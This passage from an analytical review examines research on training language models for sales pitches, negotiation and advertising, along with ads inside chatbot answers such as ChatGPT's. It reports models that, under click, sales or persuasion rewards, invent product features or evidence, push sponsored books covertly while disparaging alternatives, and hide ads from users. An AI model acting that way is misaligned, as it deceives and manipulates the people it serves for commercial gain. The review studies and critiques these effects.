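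Other recent experiments point to gains from AI writing but don't show that click training caused them. *Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) reports three randomized experiments with more than a million users of a video game company. Emails revised by an AI model raised open rates by up to 22% and click rates by up to 20%. The effects on long-term customer retention and performance varied, so the short-term gains did not reliably predict them. *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (2025) also reports benefits from personalized titles improved by a language model, in a test with over a million users of the shopping site Mercari.

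Nextdoor's 2023 finding that ChatGPT's subject lines did worse than the first words of a post therefore doesn't hold for every email. Newer models may write better, but the task also matters, because a wine shop's customers expect a sales pitch, while a neighbor's message becomes less appealing when it sounds like one.

Few of these experiments follow customers after the purchase. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) did, in field experiments at an online retailer that used generative AI in several parts of its business. Sales rose mainly because more visitors bought something, rather than because they spent more per order, and gains were larger among less experienced shoppers. Customers did not return more products or leave worse ratings. Returns and ratings would also be a useful check on a model trained on clicks, because if its emails oversold a product, more customers should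 return it.

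## Sales pitches trained on simulated shoppers

Companies that train models on clicks or sales rarely report how often the trained models write false claims. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open language models to write sales pitches that simulated shoppers preferred, then checked the pitches for misrepresentation. They concluded that the training made the models better at selling but less honest. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025) traces the name to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used Moloch, an ancient god said to demand child sacrifice, as a symbol of competition that leaves everyone worse off.

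### One product through the loop

The two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, are similar in size to the ones behind RELATE and AdLlama. Each wrote pitches for 1,024 electronics products from Amazon, and El and Zou kept another 1,024 products for testing. For a protective watch case, the training would work like this:

1. The model reads the product's description and an instruction to write a one-paragraph pitch "while staying true to the provided description". It writes out some reasoning and then a pitch. It does this twice, which gives two different pitches.
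2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays 20 shoppers with different biographies. The biographies belong to film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each shopper reads both pitches, comments on them and has to buy one of the two.
3. The pitch with more votes wins, say by 12 to 8.
4. The model trains on the result.

El and Zou compared two ways of doing the last step. Rejection fine-tuning throws away the losing pitch and trains the model to imitate the winner, including the reasoning that led to it. With π again standing for the model's probability, the error for each product is

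−log π(winning reasoning and pitch | product)

A 12–8 win counts as much as a 20–0 win, whereas Alibaba's CTOP gave more weight to larger leads. Training also uses no reward model and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the shoppers said. It adds a second error:

−λ × sum over the 20 shoppers of log π(shopper's comment | product, both pitches)

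El and Zou set λ to 1. They hoped the comments would teach the model which parts of a pitch had worked, since a vote applies to the whole text. The comments make up much of the training. Even if each were a quarter as long as the winning reasoning and pitch combined, the 20 comments together would be five times as long as that reasoning and pitch.

### Sales and misrepresentation

In the test, the simulated shoppers chose between a trained model's pitch and one from the same model before training. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, then judged whether each pitch misrepresented its product. It judged all the pitches three times, and the table gives the averages.

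| Model and training | Share of choices won against the untrained model | Misrepresentation | Flagged pitches out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% | 9 |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.08% | 1.43% | 15 |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.52% | 1.27% | 13 |
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% | 23 |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.26% | 2.41% | 25 |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.93% | 2.60% | 27 |

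Llama learned to sell better, while Qwen hardly improved. Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, but only by one to five pitches in a thousand. Chance alone would typically make two counts of this size differ by about five for Qwen and seven for Llama.

El and Zou highlight a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, from 2.28% to 2.60%, for Llama with text feedback. In two of the three rounds of judging, GPT-4o flagged 26 pitches from the untrained model and 26 from the trained one. The whole increase comes from the remaining round, in which it flagged 18 from the untrained model and 28 from the trained one. El and Zou call their results robust because the three rounds mostly agree, but repeating the judging doesn't show how much the results would change if they trained the models again.

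Qwen's results also fit poorly with the idea that models trade honesty for sales. After rejection fine-tuning, it had the largest relative rise in misrepresentation, 57%, but almost no gain in sales. If the rise is real, it may come from fine-tuning a model on its own pitches, regardless of which ones the shoppers prefer. Training another copy of Qwen on the losing pitches would test this.

A second set of experiments provides better evidence. El and Zou replaced the film characters with simple profiles of age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. Sales gains were larger, at 4.0 to 8.8 percentage points above an even split, and Qwen now improved as well. Misrepresentation rose again in all four cases, with the largest increase for Llama with text feedback, from 2.44% to 3.58%, or about 12 more pitches. It has therefore risen in all eight cases across the two sets,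 which suggests a real effect, although pairs of cases share a baseline. But the untrained Qwen's rate was 0.91% in one set and 1.17% in the other, a difference as large as several of the reported increases, even though the choice of audience could not have affected it.

### Checking the abstract against the results

The paper's abstract pairs each competitive gain with a rise in harmful content. Two of the three pairs combine results from different experiments.

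| Setting | Gain in the abstract | Source of the gain | Harm in the abstract | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 14.0% more deceptive marketing | Llama, text feedback |
| Elections | 4.9% | Llama, text feedback | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning |
| Social media | 7.5% | Qwen, text feedback | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behavior | Qwen, text feedback |

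Llama's 6.3% sales gain came with a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, and its 14.0% rise in misrepresentation came with a 5.9% sales gain. Mixing the results doesn't always exaggerate the harm. The Llama model that gained 4.9% in elections produced 26.2% more disinformation, a larger increase than the abstract states, and 8.5% more populist rhetoric, a smaller increase than stated. The abstract on the website of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, has the same mixed figures.

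The two kinds of percentage are also calculated differently. The "6.3% increase in sales" is the gap between 56.3% and an even split. Every shopper had to buy one of the two products, so total sales could not rise. The 14.0% is a relative increase in a small number, equal to 0.3 percentage points.

### Elections and social media

El and Zou used the same method for campaign speeches based on candidates' biographies and for social media posts based on news articles. For both, GPT-4o counted a text as disinformation if it contained a figure that was missing from the source. One post about a bombing in Quetta, for example, gave the death toll as 80, when the article had reported at least 78. This definition includes correct figures from the model's memory and excludes false stories without numbers.

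In elections, disinformation rose from 5.70% to 6.97% or 7.23% for Qwen, depending on the method, and from 5.08% to 6.41% for Llama with either method. The clearest increase in the paper was on social media, where Qwen's rate rose from 1.66% to 3.97% with rejection fine-tuning and 4.79% with text feedback, or from about 17 posts to as many as 49. Llama's rate on social media fell from 7.78% to 6.64% or 5.53%, even though its posts also became more popular with the simulated users.

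These results depend partly on the audience. With the simpler profiles, election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media fell slightly. El and Zou describe only the increases in populist rhetoric and sales misrepresentation as robust across both audiences.

They also tried to train GPT-4o-mini as a seller, campaigner and influencer. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the election job as unsafe but accepted the other two.

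### The judge and the low rates

When misrepresentation is this rare, small errors by the judge matter a lot. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches, it would add about ten flags per thousand, roughly as many as the untrained Qwen received in total. El and Zou labeled 20 pitches by hand, and the judge agreed with them on 18. About ten of those pitches were honest, which is too few to rule out an error rate of 1%, or even 10%, on honest pitches. Such errors would not matter much if they were equally common before and after training, but the judge may wrongly flag more pitches if training makes them more enthusiastic.

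The judge may also have missed false claims. El and Zou based the judge's question on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the US law against deceptive business practices. They asked whether a pitch would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" such practices, not whether each claim appeared in the product description. One example was a case for the Garmin Fenix 5X watch, whose description didn't mention silicone. The untrained model's pitch left out the material, the pitch after rejection fine-tuning mentioned "high-quality materials", and the pitch after text feedback said the case was silicone. A judge asked a general question about unfair practices could easily miss a claim like this.

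Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, counted invented features more directly. They had AI sellers write product listings in a simulated marketplace and checked every added feature against a complete list of the product's real ones. Under competitive pressure, the models invented features in 63% to 80% of listings, despite an instruction to be honest. These models had no sales training, but they saw their rivals' listings and only some of their own product's features, which gave them more reason to invent. The difference from El and Zou's 1% to 3% still shows how much a measured rate depends on the task and the definition.

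### Can simulated shoppers replace real ones?

*Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, calls the small number of AI personas a significant limitation. A model trained to appeal to GPT-4o-mini could learn that model's preferences instead of people's.

To test this with real people, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Llama wrote one pitch in each pair before training and the other after training with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost the same as the 55.9% among simulated shoppers.

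The statistical test treated all 925 answers as independent, although each person gave about 24 of them and each product received about 19. If answers about the same product had a correlation of 0.1, the 95% confidence interval would widen from about 53–59% to 51–62%, but the trained pitches would still probably be more appealing.

The study therefore supports the claimed gain in appeal, but it did not measure whether the preferred pitches were less accurate. No one spent money, either. A buyer who finds that the watch case isn't silicone can return it or leave a bad review, but the participants and simulated shoppers never received a product. El and Zou note that real users might know enough to penalize invented claims, and suggest training on feedback from them as future work. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with real purchases as the reward.

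Simulated customers also show too little resistance when the real customer didn't go on to buy. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen stopped the conversations at several points, had a language model write the customer's next message and compared it with the real one. For people who eventually bought, the simulated messages showed about as much interest as the real ones. For people who didn't, real customers said they were busy and stopped replying, while simulated ones asked about the price. In this group, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and 21.9% of real messages weighed up the purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones.

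After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers were considering the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. An agent trained on simulated customers would therefore overestimate how well pitching and pressure work. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest did not fix this, because its eventual buyers then became too reluctant. El and Zou's simulated shoppers could not even refuse to buy. This matters less for choosing the better of two pitches than for estimating how many people a pitch would win over.

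El and Zou also reply that AI assistants may soon do much of people's shopping, which would make a model playing a shopper a realistic stand-in for the actual buyer. There is some evidence that AI buyers would reward false claims too. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested skincare recommendations from three commercial models and found that authoritative marketing language, including invented clinical evidence, helped a product as much as an extra 0.17 stars in its rating. The benefit to each brand fell from 0.802 to 0.007 on the paper's scale when every brand used the technique. Brands that did not use it while others did got no recommendations. This is close to the trap that the name Moloch refers to, because each brand has a reason to exaggerate even though it gains almost nothing once they all do.

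### Stronger training, more invention

El and Zou's models trained for a single pass over one batch of winning pitches. Later experiments used reinforcement learning, so the models could keep building on what had worked, and most showed larger effects.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to bargain over goods such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer and the seller each had a private price limit, and the reward was the share of the gap between the limits that the trained model captured. Training the seller moved the agreed price in its favor by 35% or 47% of that gap, depending on the algorithm. An AI judge's rating of the seller's honesty, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by up to 0.72 points, despite a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A second AI judge also rated it as less honest after training. The trained seller's higher prices came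 mainly from tougher offers. When the researchers blocked its messages, it kept the price advantage, but in one setting the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to play prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, which made false claims easier to count because any claim without a basis in the list was an invention. The reward was the rise in a simulated juror's stated probability of convicting. After 100 training steps with a stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also made more invented claims when persuading a buyer to view a house, a task they had not trained on.

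Inventing evidence and arguing logically both went along with larger changes in the juror's belief, and the reward treated them alike. Some of the inventions were probably mistakes rather than deliberate lies, because the trained models also became worse at recognizing false claims when asked about them directly. The same AI model played the juror and checked the claims, so its misreadings could affect both the reward and the results.

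Training toward a commercial goal does not always clearly increase lying. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning toward business goals raised the rate of lying by only two percentage points, which could be due to chance. The scenarios included customer service agents deciding whether to grant a refund. Fifty steps may have been too few, or lying may not have earned much reward in these conversations.

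### Putting honesty in the reward

El and Zou's training objective had no penalty for false claims, so their results don't show what would happen with one. Their only safeguard was the instruction to stay true to the description. Ads from Baidu's RELATE also got worse when researchers rewarded predicted conversions without constraints on quality.

Wei, Desai and colleagues compared several safeguards. Giving the models definitions of acceptable and unacceptable tactics reduced the unacceptable ones by 6% to 14% at first, but the effect faded during training. The models sometimes listed the forbidden tactics correctly in their written reasoning just before using them. Teaching the models to detect false claims also failed, because they kept inventing evidence even after they became almost perfect at detection.

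A direct penalty worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of unacceptable tactic a model used. The juror's belief ran from 0 to 1, so using one type cancelled out a gain of 30 percentage points in belief. After 200 steps, the models used less than half as many unacceptable tactics as before training. But their persuasiveness rose by only about a quarter, whereas training without the penalty had raised it by 76% for the smaller model and more than doubled it for the larger one. The penalty reduced coercive tactics more than distortions of fact. The best results came from first training the models on honest arguments written by a stronger model and then adding the penalty.

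This kind of penalty needs something to check claims against, such as a list of evidence or a landing page. An online marketplace often can't verify what a seller says, but it does receive complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues proposed lowering a seller's reputation, on a scale from 0 to 1, by

c × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)

where *c* sets the overall strength. There is no penalty below 7.5%, because even honest sellers get some mistaken complaints. With a complaint rate of 10%, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero. The researchers assumed that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so each complaint is a sign of more deception. In simulations, AI sellers invented far fewer features once this cost them sales, but only when they also received a note after each loss of reputation asking them to reconsider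 what they had done.

Some commercial systems already check accuracy during training. *Interactor* (2026), a system that writes descriptions for search ads, combines a click predictor trained on real users' clicks with a reward for consistency with the landing page. The AI model that judges consistency agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of 200 examples. Javo, the sales chatbot, relied instead on training examples that ruled out invented claims.

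*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes a broader objective for sales agents. In replayed commercial conversations, an instruction to sell made a model offer the customer a next step more often, but also led it to make commitments that it had no basis for. The proposed agent would instead maximize

genuine progress toward a sale − λ × misrepresented actions

within limits on how poorly a product may fit the customer's needs, how weakly the evidence may support a claim and how much harm the customer may suffer. Progress would count only if the customer's needs matched the offer and the agent had permission to make it. The agent could also decline to sell when no product was suitable, an option that El and Zou's models never had. The objective is a design proposal, and the paper does not train a model on it.

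## Ads written into chatbot answers

As OpenAI and other companies bring ads to chatbots, researchers have begun to study ads written into the answers. Unlike shoppers who open a sales chat, people who ask a general-purpose assistant for advice may not expect a sales message in the answer.

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether they need new boots for a week of hill walking in October, and an invented brand, Fellmark, is advertising.

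| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| No ad | "Probably not, if your old boots still grip. You can renew the waterproofing for about $10. If the soles are worn, Fellmark and Corrie both sell a waterproof pair for about $150." |
| Labeled ad | The same answer, followed by a separate box: "Sponsored: Fellmark Ridge boots, $150, free returns." |
| Persuasion inside the answer | "October hills are wet, so good boots matter. For a whole week of walking, the Fellmark Ridge is a perfect match, and walkers love its grip. Corrie sells a waterproof pair too, though some people find it stiff." |

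A reader who ignores the box in the second version still gets the advice. The third version leaves out the option of keeping the old boots. Every sentence in it could be true, so a penalty like Microsoft's for false claims would not catch the omission. A label beside Fellmark's name would show who had paid, but readers still wouldn't learn about the missing option.

### An experiment with 2,012 readers

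Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how much this kind of answer can change what people choose. They recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read ebooks. Each picked one book from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it afterwards.

The software marked a random fifth of the books it showed as sponsored, so they were no better than the others on average. People choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot that showed five books at a time. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models, three American (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2).

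| Version | Treatment of sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Top of the page, no label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | First in the row, neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | Chatbot promotes them without saying so | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with disclosure | Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
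| Chat, subtle persuasion | Chatbot promotes them and tries to avoid notice | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting a sponsored book first made little difference, but active persuasion roughly tripled the share of people who chose one. Assuming the persuasion turned nobody away from sponsored books, about half of the people who would otherwise have chosen a non-sponsored book (41 of every 80) switched to a sponsored one. The five models did not differ significantly.

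The researchers gave each chatbot instructions before the conversation, telling it to "strongly nudge the user to select sponsored products". They did not train the models on sales or clicks, so the experiment shows what ordinary assistants can do when a company tells them to sell, but not whether training on purchases would make them better at it.

### What people noticed

After choosing, participants said whether the chatbot had seemed biased and, if so, towards which books. The detection score is the share of the books each participant named that were sponsored, averaged across participants, with a zero for anyone who reported no bias. In the main persuasion version, only 22.3% reported any bias, although those who did usually named sponsored books.

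Disclosure labels doubled the detection score but lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points. That difference was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so labels could help a fair amount or not at all. This comparison is also weaker than the others because the version without labels ran in January and the one with labels ran in February, with different participants. The detection score of 35.1% may understate how many people noticed the labels, since some may have seen them without thinking of the chatbot as biased.

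Participants could also swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that persuaded readers really wanted the book they chose. They then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion versions, or roughly one in eight of those who had kept it, but barely changed in the search version.

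This experiment is better evidence of persuasion than a click because sponsorship was assigned at random, which shows what people would have chosen without the pitch. But the participants spent no money of their own, and choosing between free novels matters less than choosing a loan or a medicine.

### Praise for one book, caveats for the rest

Salvi and colleagues compared how the chatbots described sponsored and unsponsored books. In the main persuasion version, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books. Links to the reader's tastes were 65 points more common, and appeals to popularity were 33 points more common. Claims that the catalog contradicted, such as an inflated rating, were only 3 points more common.

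The chatbots also made unsponsored books sound less attractive. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for these books, and flat descriptions that gave no reason to read the book were 42 points more common. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

These two ways of playing down rivals were most strongly linked to people choosing a sponsored book. Praise had no clear link, probably because nearly every sponsored book received it, which left few unpraised ones for comparison. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these links don't prove that any tactic caused people's choices.

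For the subtle version, the researchers told the chatbots to keep the descriptions similar in length. The difference in length shrank to 29 words and the chatbots used fewer caveats, but people still chose sponsored books twice as often as expected by chance.

### Training answers to earn advertising revenue

A company could also train the model itself to sell. *LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this, developed at Alibaba's shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. The model, a version of Qwen3 with about 4 billion parameters, receives a user's question and profile and a list of 100 ads, each with a bid, the amount its advertiser will pay for a click. The model writes the answer and selects which ads to include in it.

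The training objective has three parts:

sum over the ads of (bid × chance of a click) − penalty for too many ads or formatting errors − β × KL

The first part is the expected revenue, and the last is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. To score a single answer, the researchers use

reward = sum of (bid × predicted chance of a click) − 10 × (number of ads)² − 500 if the format is wrong

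Here is how the formula would score three answers to the boots question if Fellmark bid 40. The click rates are invented.

| Answer | Predicted chance of a click | Expected revenue | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ad | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest advice, then a plain mention of Fellmark | 20% | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Persuasion for Fellmark throughout | 50% | 20 | 10 | +10 |

Training would favor the persuasive answer. If Fellmark bid only 15, that answer would score 7.5 − 10 = −2.5, and training would favor the answer without an ad instead. The advice would therefore depend on a bid the user never saw.

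Because the penalty is based on the square of the number of ads, each additional ad increases it by more than the last. The penalty is 10 for one ad, 40 for two and 90 for three, so a second ad has to add at least 30 to the rest of the reward to be worth including.

The reward doesn't measure whether the answer is correct or useful. For example, a reader who renews the waterproofing on their old boots adds nothing to it. Zhao and colleagues write that the reward could include accuracy and trust, but they left these out to study the auction by itself. The KL penalty partly protects the quality of the answer, but in practice each round of training penalizes drift only from the previous round's model, so drift from the original can build up.

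### How the click model learns

No public records show which ads people click inside chatbot answers, so a second copy of Qwen3 plays the user. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The current model writes ten answers to each of 12,000 questions, and the simulated user decides which ads to click.
2. A click model trains on these decisions. It reads the question and the full answer, along with codes for the user and the ad, and predicts the chance of a click.
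3. The language model writes five new answers to each question, with new random bids, and the reward formula scores them.
4. The answer with the highest reward becomes the winner, and any answer more than 10 points behind it becomes a loser. The language model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

The next round starts with clicks on the new model's answers. This reduces a problem Microsoft had with its search ads, where the click predictor was trained only on human-written text. The click model's inputs also include the answer, and when the researchers removed it, revenue after training was 55% lower. The click model had evidently learned something from the text around an ad, not only which products suit which users.

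### More revenue from about as many clicks

The researchers tested the trained model on 3,000 new questions, with bids between 1 and 100. Multiplying ads per answer by clicks per ad gives the number of clicks per answer, and dividing revenue by that number gives the average price of a click.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ads per answer | 4.42 | 2.44 |
| Clicks per ad shown | 44% | 76% |
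| Clicks per answer | 1.96 | 1.86 |
| Average price of a click | 36 | 92 |
| Revenue per answer | 70 | 171 |

Revenue more than doubled even though clicks per answer fell slightly, because more of the clicks went to advertisers who paid more. In a separate test, raising one advertiser's bid while the others stayed the same made no consistent difference to its ad's clicks before training, but brought it more clicks after three rounds of training.

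The trained model gave users fewer ads, and some of these fitted the question better. For a question about nourishing soups for children and elderly people, the original model recommended a sofa. The trained model recommended a vitamin B12 supplement, with the claim that it could support children's appetite and mental clarity.

In response to another question, about family hikes near Shanghai, the trained model recommended clip-on earphones for children and credited them with "hearing protection". Zhao and colleagues' published prompt gives the model only each ad's number, title and bid, so the model had no information to support that claim. The untrained model also made unsupported claims, including one about non-slip basketball shoes. Training therefore didn't create the problem, but the reward doesn't discourage it.

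The click figures also depend heavily on the simulated user. It is instructed that it is more likely to click an ad that blends into the answer, so a model that learns to blend ads in will score well almost by design. Zhao and colleagues compared its decisions with those of three human judges on 703 ads and found 75% agreement. The judges worked for the researchers' organization and reported what they would click, rather than actually clicking ads while looking for advice.

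### Estimating clicks without click records

A score for how much an ad makes people want to click could replace some of the missing records. *NaiAD* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 58,999 answers containing ads, nearly all written by Claude Opus 4.5. Each answer has separate scores from 1 to 5 for its relevance, its coherence, how well the ad presents the product, and click-through intent.

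Judges score click-through intent by imagining they are the user. A 1 means the ad makes the user want to stop reading, and a 5 means it makes them strongly want to click. Six people scored 684 answers, and a language model, Qwen3.6-Plus, scored the rest. The researchers then adjusted the model's scores to resemble the human ones.

They measured the remaining mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the scores would have to move for the two distributions to match.

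| Score | Distance before adjustment | Distance after adjustment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.46 | 0.14 | 70% |
| Coherence | 0.89 | 0.14 | 85% |
| Presentation of the product | 0.64 | 0.23 | 64% |
| Click-through intent | 0.37 | 0.29 | 21% |

Click-through intent was the hardest score to adjust. For each of the four scores, the researchers compared two methods and kept the one that left the smaller distance from the human scores. The first was a decision tree, which sorts answers into groups and applies a separate correction to each, and the second was a regression formula that predicts the human score from the language model's score. For click-through intent, no formula did better than giving every answer the average human score, after allowing for the formulas' complexity, so the researchers used the tree. It accounted for about 33% of the variation in human scores for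 click-through intent, compared with 59% for a tree for coherence.

Zhang and colleagues describe clicking as a highly subjective decision with a threshold, because a person is either persuaded enough to click or not. Someone whose boots have just split will judge the Fellmark ad differently from someone with a new pair, and a text-based score is unlikely to capture that difference.

Even a distance of zero would show only that the two sets of scores were distributed the same way. Swapping the scores of a good ad and a bad one would leave the distance unchanged. The human scores are themselves guesses about what people would click.

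The dataset can still be used for training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-Plus on 10,014 high-quality answers, and its average click-intent score on 100 test questions rose from 2.70 to 3.34. Relevance and coherence also rose, which suggests that ads need not make an answer worse. But the scoring system was also based on Qwen3.6-Plus, so the gain may partly reflect the model's own biases. The instructions for writing the best examples called for ads that were "virtually undetectable", although Zhang and colleagues say any real system should label them clearly.

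### A formula for wanting to click

Some of the same researchers tried another approach. Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses*, first asked a language model to judge ads while playing people with different personalities. The personality changed how the model wrote but hardly affected its scores. They therefore had the model rate six qualities of each ad, including relevance, writing and urgency, and added personality through a formula:

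click intent = writing quality × (relevance ÷ 5) × (1 + 0.5 × personality effect)

The personality effect lies between −1 and 1 and depends on how well the person's traits fit the ad. For example, people who are open to new experiences respond more to novelty. Suppose the boots ad scores 4 for writing and 5 for relevance. A person with an effect of 0.2 gives it 4 × 1 × 1.1 = 4.4, and one with an effect of −0.2 gives it 3.6. The final label is the average score from 30 simulated people.

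The formula measures traits relative to the population average, so positive and negative effects should mostly cancel out, leaving something close to writing quality multiplied by relevance. That is a sensible guess at what attracts clicks, but it leaves out how close the user is to buying, as Turner-Smith and colleagues acknowledge.

They trained a small model to predict these labels from the text, and its predictions on new answers had a correlation of 0.82 with the labels. Separately, five people chose which ad in each of 100 pairs seemed more likely to get a click. The majority agreed with the model on 92 pairs. This supports the model's ranking of ads but gives little information about how many people would click.

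Turner-Smith and colleagues justify their approach partly by saying that NaiAD reports a value of 0.291 for Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between raters. But in NaiAD, 0.2912 is the Wasserstein distance for click-through intent after adjustment, so it does not show that the human judges disagreed.

### Charging for a more clickable answer

The click-intent score can also set prices. In the design by Turner-Smith and colleagues, a bid of 10 buys ten candidate answers, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Nextdoor used the same best-of-N selection for subject lines.

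The advertiser pays for the improvement. For each step up in the bid, the charge is

previous bid × increase in expected clicks

In a worked example, the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and treated them as click rates. Raising the bid from 1 to 2 increased the rate from 0.621 to 0.647, so that step cost the advertiser 1 × 0.026 = 0.026. Under this rule, an advertiser does best by bidding what a click is worth to it. Higher bids gained the advertiser little in this example, since going from one candidate to 30 raised the average score only from 3.48 to 3.76 out of 5. More varied candidates would make a high bid more valuable.

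In *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a different design, which sells advertisers influence over the model's internal workings. They look for the neurons, or small computing units, that contribute most to the model producing a particular brand's name. While the model writes, the system multiplies those neurons' activity, which makes the brand more prominent in the answer. Advertisers use a menu of prices to choose how many neurons to amplify.

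This method doesn't require training on clicks, and the platform sets its prices using a language model's ratings instead of click rates. Advertisers' influence may be hard to label because it can change the wording of the whole answer instead of adding a separate passage.

### Prototypes and real products

LLM-Auction, the NaiAD models, the click-intent scorer and neuron auctions are research prototypes, and none learned from the clicks of real chatbot users. Zhao and colleagues call their training procedure an offline prototype. They say that companies place chatbot ads outside the answer, for example in fixed slots attached to it.

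None of this research shows that a company trains its assistant's answers to earn advertising revenue. This lack of published examples is only weak evidence that no company does, because companies don't have to publish such systems. Alibaba already trains product titles on real clicks with CTOP, and Zhao and colleagues designed LLM-Auction so that real click records could replace the simulated ones. A company that runs clickable ads in a chatbot can collect real click records as part of its normal business.

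## Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads to some ChatGPT users in the United States on 9 February 2026. A month earlier, it had promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers.

A company with records of ad clicks and purchases can use them to choose which ad each person sees, to train a model that writes ads, as Meta did with AdLlama, or to train the assistant that answers people's questions. OpenAI has confirmed that it uses them to choose ads, but has said much less about whether it uses them to train either kind of model.

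### From a first test to automatic rewriting

The ads appear in labeled boxes below ChatGPT's answers. Adults see them on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, but not on the more expensive plans. Free users can turn ads off if they accept lower usage limits.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) records that the company announced ad pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August. *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, from the British advertising trade body IPA, reports that an expansion to 31 European markets is under way.

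In May, OpenAI opened Ads Manager, a website where businesses can buy ads without going through a sales team or an agency. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that the company aimed for $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Each later change brought OpenAI more data or gave its models more to write.

| Start in 2026 | Change | Data for OpenAI | Text written by AI |
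|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | First ads in the US | Views, clicks, hidden ads and complaints | None; advertisers supply the ads |
| 5 May | Self-service buying | Ads, bids and results from many more businesses | None at first; draft ads from July |
| Early June | Conversion-optimized campaigns | Purchases and sign-ups on advertisers' websites, now used to steer ads | None |
| 16 September | Sponsored Agents and more AI tools for making ads | Conversations with an advertiser's agent | The agent's replies; suggested ads |
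| 30 October | Automatic changes to ads, on by default | Results for the new versions | Headlines, descriptions and translations |

### How OpenAI chooses an ad

In *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, OpenAI says it selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes". Its system considers the current conversation, the ad's text and landing page, and hints from the advertiser about suitable topics. If the user allows personalization, it can also use past chats, saved memories and earlier reactions to ads.

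Eligible ads then compete in a relevance-weighted second-price auction. OpenAI doesn't give the formula in the guide, but a common version multiplies each bid by a relevance score. Suppose Fellmark, the invented boot brand, bids $3 per click with a relevance of 0.8, and a travel company bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5. Fellmark wins with a score of 2.4 to 2.0. It pays the lowest bid that would have matched its rival's score, which is 2.0 ÷ 0.8, or $2.50 per click.

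OpenAI recommends that advertisers who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. If 2% of clicks led to a purchase, as in the boots example, a shop paying those amounts would spend $150 to $250 on ads for every pair it sold. Fellmark's boots cost $150, so a shop like this needs visitors who are much more likely to buy than average.

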